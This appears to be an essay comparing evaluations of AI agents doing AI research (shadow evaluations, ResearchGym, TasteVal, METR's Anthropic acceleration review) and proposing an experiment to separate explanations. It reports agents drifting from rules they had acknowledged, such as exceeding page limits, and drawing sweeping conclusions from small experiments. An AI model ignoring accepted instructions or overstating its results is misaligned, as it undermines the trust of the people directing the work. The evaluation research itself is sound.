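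Someone who reads an agent's log and judges its memory, planning and social skill does much the same job as these assessors. If the run went badly, all three may look poor. An agent that seems to have a poor memory when running a shop might still keep excellent notes on a programming project. In that case, "poor memory" describes how it ran the shop rather than a component capability that would help predict its other work.

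### How far the comparison holds

Agents are easier to study than people in one respect, because an evaluator can restart an agent from the same state as often as the budget allows, without practice or tiredness affecting the next run. Repeated runs can show whether an agent is weak at a task or inconsistent. This advantage disappears when an agent keeps its memory for months, as in AI Village, or changes the environment in which the next run starts.

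In other respects, the evidence about agents is worse. All the candidates in an assessment centre go through the same exercises, whereas the compiler, the shop and the Village used different models, tools and amounts of human help, any of which could explain a difference between the projects. Generalisability theory also treats tasks as a random sample from a larger set, but researchers often choose an open-ended project because they expect it to be just within reach or to attract attention. Twenty projects chosen that way could give a stable ranking of agents, but the wrong one for ordinary work.

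How much agents' results vary between tasks and between repeated runs is also uncertain. In METR's data, repeated runs of a task usually ended the same way, which suggests that the choice of tasks matters a great deal. But in the experiment by Wiedmann and colleagues, more than half of the variance came from repeated runs of the same configuration. To know how to divide a budget between more tasks and more runs, an evaluator would need a pilot study with several tasks and several runs of each.

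None of this undermines a claim that an agent completed a particular project once, because that claim isn't about other tasks. To find out whether a memory weakness generalises, evaluators could give the same agents several projects that depend on memory and have different people judge each project. If the agents that lose track of things in one project also do so in the others, a developer has good reason to work on memory in general. Otherwise, it makes more sense to fix the particular failure, such as a shopkeeping agent forgetting its own staff policy.

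## AI research as a test case

Evaluators have recently tested agents on AI research with component tests, automatically graded projects and open-ended trials. The results seem to conflict. In TasteVal, Jaffe and Sherburn found that the best model designed experiments more efficiently than the best human experts. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Peter Kirgis, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues found that agents showed poor research judgment and wrote papers that experts rejected.

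### Shadow evaluations

Kirgis and colleagues call their method a shadow evaluation. They take the central question of a good paper that is not yet public, give it to an agent, and ask the paper's authors to grade the result as they would a conference submission. The agent can't look up the answer, and the graders have spent months on the same question. Ordinary peer review is a weaker test. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has twice assigned the same submissions to two committees, and the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and announce only the ones that are accepted.

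The two papers in the study were submissions to NeurIPS 2026. The first, which the study calls the Personas paper, asks whether researchers can measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights. The second, the TabPFN paper, concerns models that make predictions from a table of examples without further training. It asks for a detector that warns when such a model becomes less accurate because new data differ from the examples. The detector must work without the correct answers for the new data and must exploit something particular to this kind of model.

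Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, the scaffold from the App Store project. It had six days, $3,000 in model credits, separate credits for GPUs (the chips that run AI experiments), a virtual computer and access to the open web. It could check its remaining time and money, delegate work to subagents, and send its drafts to a reviewing subagent and three outside AI reviewing tools. The researchers behind the papers wrote the research questions without hinting at promising approaches, and helped set the budgets. People intervened three times: to fix a fault in OpenClaw, to extend the deadline from five days to six, and to ask for clearer writing.

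| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2, reject | 1, strong reject |
| Grader's confidence (out of 5) | 4 | 5 |

David Africa, who graded the Personas paper, found little justification for its choice of traits, measures and training data. Viet Nguyen, who graded the TabPFN paper, objected to its main inference, in which the agent tested a few signals from inside the model, found none useful, and concluded that no such signal could help. The agent recommended an alarm that didn't use the model's internals and closely resembled published methods. The alarm's AUROC was 0.76 on artificial changes in the data but only 0.60 on real ones, not much better than guessing.

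The agents did much better at the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing GPU machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete documents. The OpenClaw fault was the only technical obstacle they couldn't overcome. Before the runs, nine of the 11 coauthors had predicted that an agent would get stuck in errors it couldn't resolve. Both graders also thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to the graders' own early ideas.

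From the logs, Kirgis and colleagues identified five recurring failures:

1. **Judgment.** The agents didn't recognise what a publishable paper requires, and drew conclusions from small, hand-picked or artificial datasets.
2. **Creative problem solving.** When AI reviewers found basic faults, the agents narrowed their claims and added caveats instead of redesigning the research.
3. **Backtracking.** The TabPFN agent rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours and never fundamentally changed direction again, with more than 100 hours left.
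4. **Awareness of resources.** The Personas agent spent just over a third of its model credits, and the TabPFN agent about 40%.
5. **Instruction drift.** The agents stopped following rules they had acknowledged earlier. Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, and only one agent used its credit for the best reviewing tool.

### How far the logs support the diagnosis

The unspent credits and the extra pages are documented, but attributing them to a lack of judgment or creativity is an interpretation, and the study's coauthors disagreed about it. Some thought the agents had locked themselves into early conclusions or were short-sighted, rather than uncreative. Kirgis and colleagues say they chose the label "creative problem solving" because it describes what the task required at that point, so the label does not identify a cause.

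The logs show that the AI reviewers raised many of the experts' objections, including the hand-picked traits and the sweeping conclusion from a handful of signals, so the agents had the right criticism and failed to act on it. They may have misjudged which faults mattered most, since the reviews listed serious ones alongside many minor ones, or they may have known which mattered but not known how to fix them. The reviews also don't show that AI can recognise good research, because the agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft in fifteen rounds, and every draft may have deserved rejection.

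The evidence for poor backtracking is weaker. Kirgis and colleagues argue that the agents rejected their best ideas too quickly, after experiments too small to settle anything. But Nguyen wrote in his review that, in his experience, the internal signals the TabPFN agent tried don't work. The agent may therefore have been right to drop them, even if its experiments didn't prove it. If so, its mistakes were claiming too much and not finding a better idea, without which it had little reason to start again. The agents also had to produce a paper and couldn't report that they had failed, which may have encouraged the TabPFN agent to write up a negative result.

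Some of the instruction drift may come from the scaffold. The OpenClaw fault forced 14 resets in the TabPFN run and five in the Personas run, and the agent lost some of its accumulated context each time. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that the resets mattered, because the two runs failed in similar ways. But with one main run per question, they can't rule out an effect, and the run with more resets got the lower score. The agents were also supposed to explore for 48 hours before writing, but the rules allowed a subagent to end this period early if it judged the exploration sufficient. The Personas agent settled on a method after five hours.

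An evaluator could test these diagnoses by copying the TabPFN run at hour 14 and continuing it in four ways. The first copy would carry on unchanged. The second would be forced to restart without its earlier notes, much as Li and colleagues restarted DeepSeek. The third would receive the experts' most serious objection without the others, and the fourth would receive a promising new approach. If a forced restart were enough to produce a good paper, the agent's main weakness would have been backtracking. If the agent needed the objection singled out, its main weakness would have been judging which criticism mattered. If only the new approach helped, the agent would have lacked ideas. Each continuation would need several runs.

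### A second model and possible bias

To check whether OpenClaw had caused the poor results, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold, with the same time and money. This agent also made no new contribution and ran experiments that were too small. Its draft had badly formatted figures and no appendices, but the agent found and used a real dataset of the kind the question required. The repeat makes it less likely that a fault in OpenClaw or a peculiarity of Opus 4.8 explains the results.

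The first two agents left more than half of their credits unspent, while GPT-5.6 Sol used up all $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours remaining. It had only a few hundred dollars left when it began writing. Kirgis and colleagues count both as poor awareness of resources, but the problems call for different fixes, because the first two agents stopped too early and GPT-5.6 Sol spent too quickly. They report expert scores only for the two original runs.

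The study is unusually open about its possible biases. Some members of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, and they acknowledge that this could have influenced the design and which failures they noticed in the logs. The graders are coauthors of the study, knew that an AI had written the papers, and had already answered the questions in their own way. Africa, one of the graders, complained that the agent's paper missed the point of his own, in a side comment he said he would leave out of a real review. The agent had never seen Africa's paper, so the complaint reflects his expectations more than the agent's work.

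The graders' main objections are to the data and the inferences, and these are more specific and easier to check. The team published the reviews and other materials, but held back the detailed logs and the agent's paper for the project that was not yet public. It plans to run GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Fable 5 on more papers. It couldn't test Fable 5 in the first round because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. The findings therefore apply to Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both older than the best models in TasteVal.

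### ResearchGym

A project can also cover research from the first idea to the final result and still have an automatic grader. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) turns five papers that leading conferences highlighted in 2025 into projects. It removes each paper's new method but keeps the data, the grading program and the earlier methods that the paper improved on. The agent has to invent its own method that beats the earlier ones. The five projects contain 39 subtasks, most of which test the method on a different dataset or in a different setting.

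An agent based on GPT-5 attempted each project three times, with 12 hours and $10 in model fees per run. It beat the best earlier method in one of the 15 runs and completed 26.5% of the subtasks on average. The successful run, on explaining predictions about time series, also beat the withheld method on the benchmark's overall measure, which averages two results. Compared with the best earlier method, the agent did about 31% better on one result and 8% worse on the other, for an average gain of 11.5%.

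Garikaparthi and colleagues also tested whether the agent lacked good ideas or failed to carry them out. They gave it a short description of the withheld method's main idea, a form of oracle input. The agent still didn't beat the earlier methods on any project. On one project, it understood the hint and planned to build a program that generates training data, but the program never generated any. The result was less than 2% of the withheld method's. The researchers concluded that execution was a bigger obstacle than ideas.

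The paper's own figures suggest that ideas could be more valuable than it concludes. With the hint, the agent completed an average of 56% of the subtasks, and its main scores averaged 53% of the withheld methods' scores. Without it, the averages were 26.5% and 39%. The conclusion that hints barely helped comes partly from comparing hinted runs with the best of three ordinary runs. The hinted results vary too much between projects to measure the benefit, but they don't show it was small.

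The agents' ideas were also very similar. In one project, on models that keep learning new categories, agents in more than 20 runs all combined the same two familiar techniques under different names. Extra time didn't help much. Progress usually stopped after about nine hours, and when the researchers gave the best runs another 12 hours and $10, the agents spent much of it on retries. In one run, an agent sent more than 55 messages to monitor a training job without noticing that it had stalled.

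In the shadow evaluations, by contrast, engineering was the agents' strength. Newer models and larger budgets ($3,000 rather than $10) probably explain part of this difference. Once an agent can run experiments reliably, poor choices of experiment become its main limitation, so two studies can reach different conclusions about which component is weakest and both be correct.

### Acceleration at Anthropic

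Developers also use models in their own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on about 11 weeks of access to the company's internal data and staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, although it wouldn't have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times. It attributed much of the acceleration to AI. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had been rising at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

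This is consistent with the shadow evaluations, because it isn't evidence that agents can do research alone. Staff told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role. If people choose the problems and decide which results to trust, an assistant with poor judgment can still save them a lot of time.

The gain for a whole company can also be much smaller than the gain for one person. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), employees estimated in informal polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because faster individuals don't speed up a company by the same factor. For example, if AI made 55% of the work 12 times faster and left the rest unchanged, the work as a whole would go only about twice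 as fast.

METR was less certain about progress on broader, less clearly specified tasks, and warned that the index could overestimate the acceleration because it focuses on verifiable tasks. Outsiders have to rely heavily on METR's judgment, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

### Why the verdicts differ

TasteVal, ResearchGym and the shadow evaluations differ in several ways at once:

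| | TasteVal | ResearchGym | Shadow evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent receives | Problem, data and scoring rule | Problem, data, grading program and earlier methods | Research question and background |
| Feedback during the run | A score for each submission | A score on request | AI reviews |
| Who writes the code | A separate Coder | The agent | The agent |
| Standard of comparison | Best expert attempt with the same budget | Best earlier method | Acceptance at a leading conference |
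| Main models | 20 models, up to Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol |

The results conflict partly because TasteVal included a newer model. Opus 5.5 beat the experts in TasteVal, but Opus 4.8, the main model in the shadow evaluations, did slightly worse than the experts (a multiplier of 0.84, 95% confidence interval 0.45 to 1.78). This doesn't explain how a model can come close to the best experts in TasteVal and write papers that experts reject in the shadow evaluations. Opus 5.5 might do better on a shadow evaluation, but METR's November tests give some reason to doubt it, since METR staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful.

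The separate Coder probably does little to explain the rejections. Opus 4.8 did about as well in TasteVal when it wrote the code itself, and the agents in the shadow evaluations had little trouble with programming.

Numerical feedback is a more promising explanation. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method, the older Opus 4.5 lost 60% of its multiplier, slightly more than Opus 5.0 did, although neither drop was statistically significant. Both models then built their own tests. Opus 5.0 often used public data that matched its guess about the hidden test. Opus 4.5 mostly reused its training data, and its tests often predicted the real score poorly. The agents in the shadow evaluations similarly had to decide what data would settle the question, and they chose badly.

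A reliable score may also hide poor judgment by limiting the harm it does. Fable 5.1 beat the expert baseline in TasteVal although it seldom checked for chance variation and rarely abandoned an idea partway through an experiment, weaknesses that resemble those in the shadow evaluations. In TasteVal, a bad score soon exposes a bad idea that an agent could pursue for days on an open question. But feedback alone isn't enough, since GPT-5 could ask for a score at any time in ResearchGym and still did poorly. It was also far behind the experts in TasteVal, where another model wrote the code, so its problems probably weren't limited to execution.

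The difference between a given problem and an open one is smaller than it first appears. The agents in the shadow evaluations didn't choose their research questions, so none of the three studies tests whether a model can find a problem worth solving. The agents did choose their hypotheses, their data and the claim their paper would defend. No experiment has varied how much an agent can choose while keeping the model, the feedback and the standard of success the same.

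The different standards of success probably matter too. A TasteVal submission can get an excellent score by combining known techniques, but a conference reviewer also expects a new contribution, a sound argument and clear writing. Novelty can't be the whole explanation, because Africa rejected the Personas paper despite giving it 3 out of 4 for originality.

The human effort behind each standard also differs. The experts in TasteVal had the same 120 hours as the models, while the two unpublished papers took months of human work. Nobody gave a human researcher six days to answer the same questions, and a paper written by a human in that time might also have been rejected. Both studies could be right, because a model could do better than an expert with a week but worse than a team with several months.

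### An experiment to separate the explanations

Testing the remaining explanations would take a set of unpublished questions whose answers a program can score. The TabPFN question is suitable, because a program can check whether a detector raises an alarm when accuracy really falls. Evaluators could give ten such questions to Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.5, each working alone in the same scaffold for six days, under three conditions:

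1. The agent receives the question, suitable data and a score for every attempt.
2. The agent receives the question and the data, but no scores.
3. The agent receives only the question.

A different human researcher would do each run under the same conditions. A program would then score every method on hidden data. An editor would put all the papers into a similar style so that experts could grade them without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one.

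| Result | Explanation it would support |
|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 does well in all three conditions and Opus 4.8 does not | Newer models |
| Scores on hidden data fall between conditions 1 and 2 | Numerical feedback |
| Scores fall again between conditions 2 and 3 | Freedom to choose the data and the test |
| Methods score well but experts reject the papers | The standard of publishability |
| Experts also reject the papers that people wrote in six days | The amount of human effort behind the standard |

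Several of these results could occur together, and their sizes would show how much each explanation contributes. The 60 agent runs would cost up to $180,000 in model fees if they had the same budget as the shadow evaluations. Thirty human runs would add about $270,000 if they cost as much as those in TasteVal.
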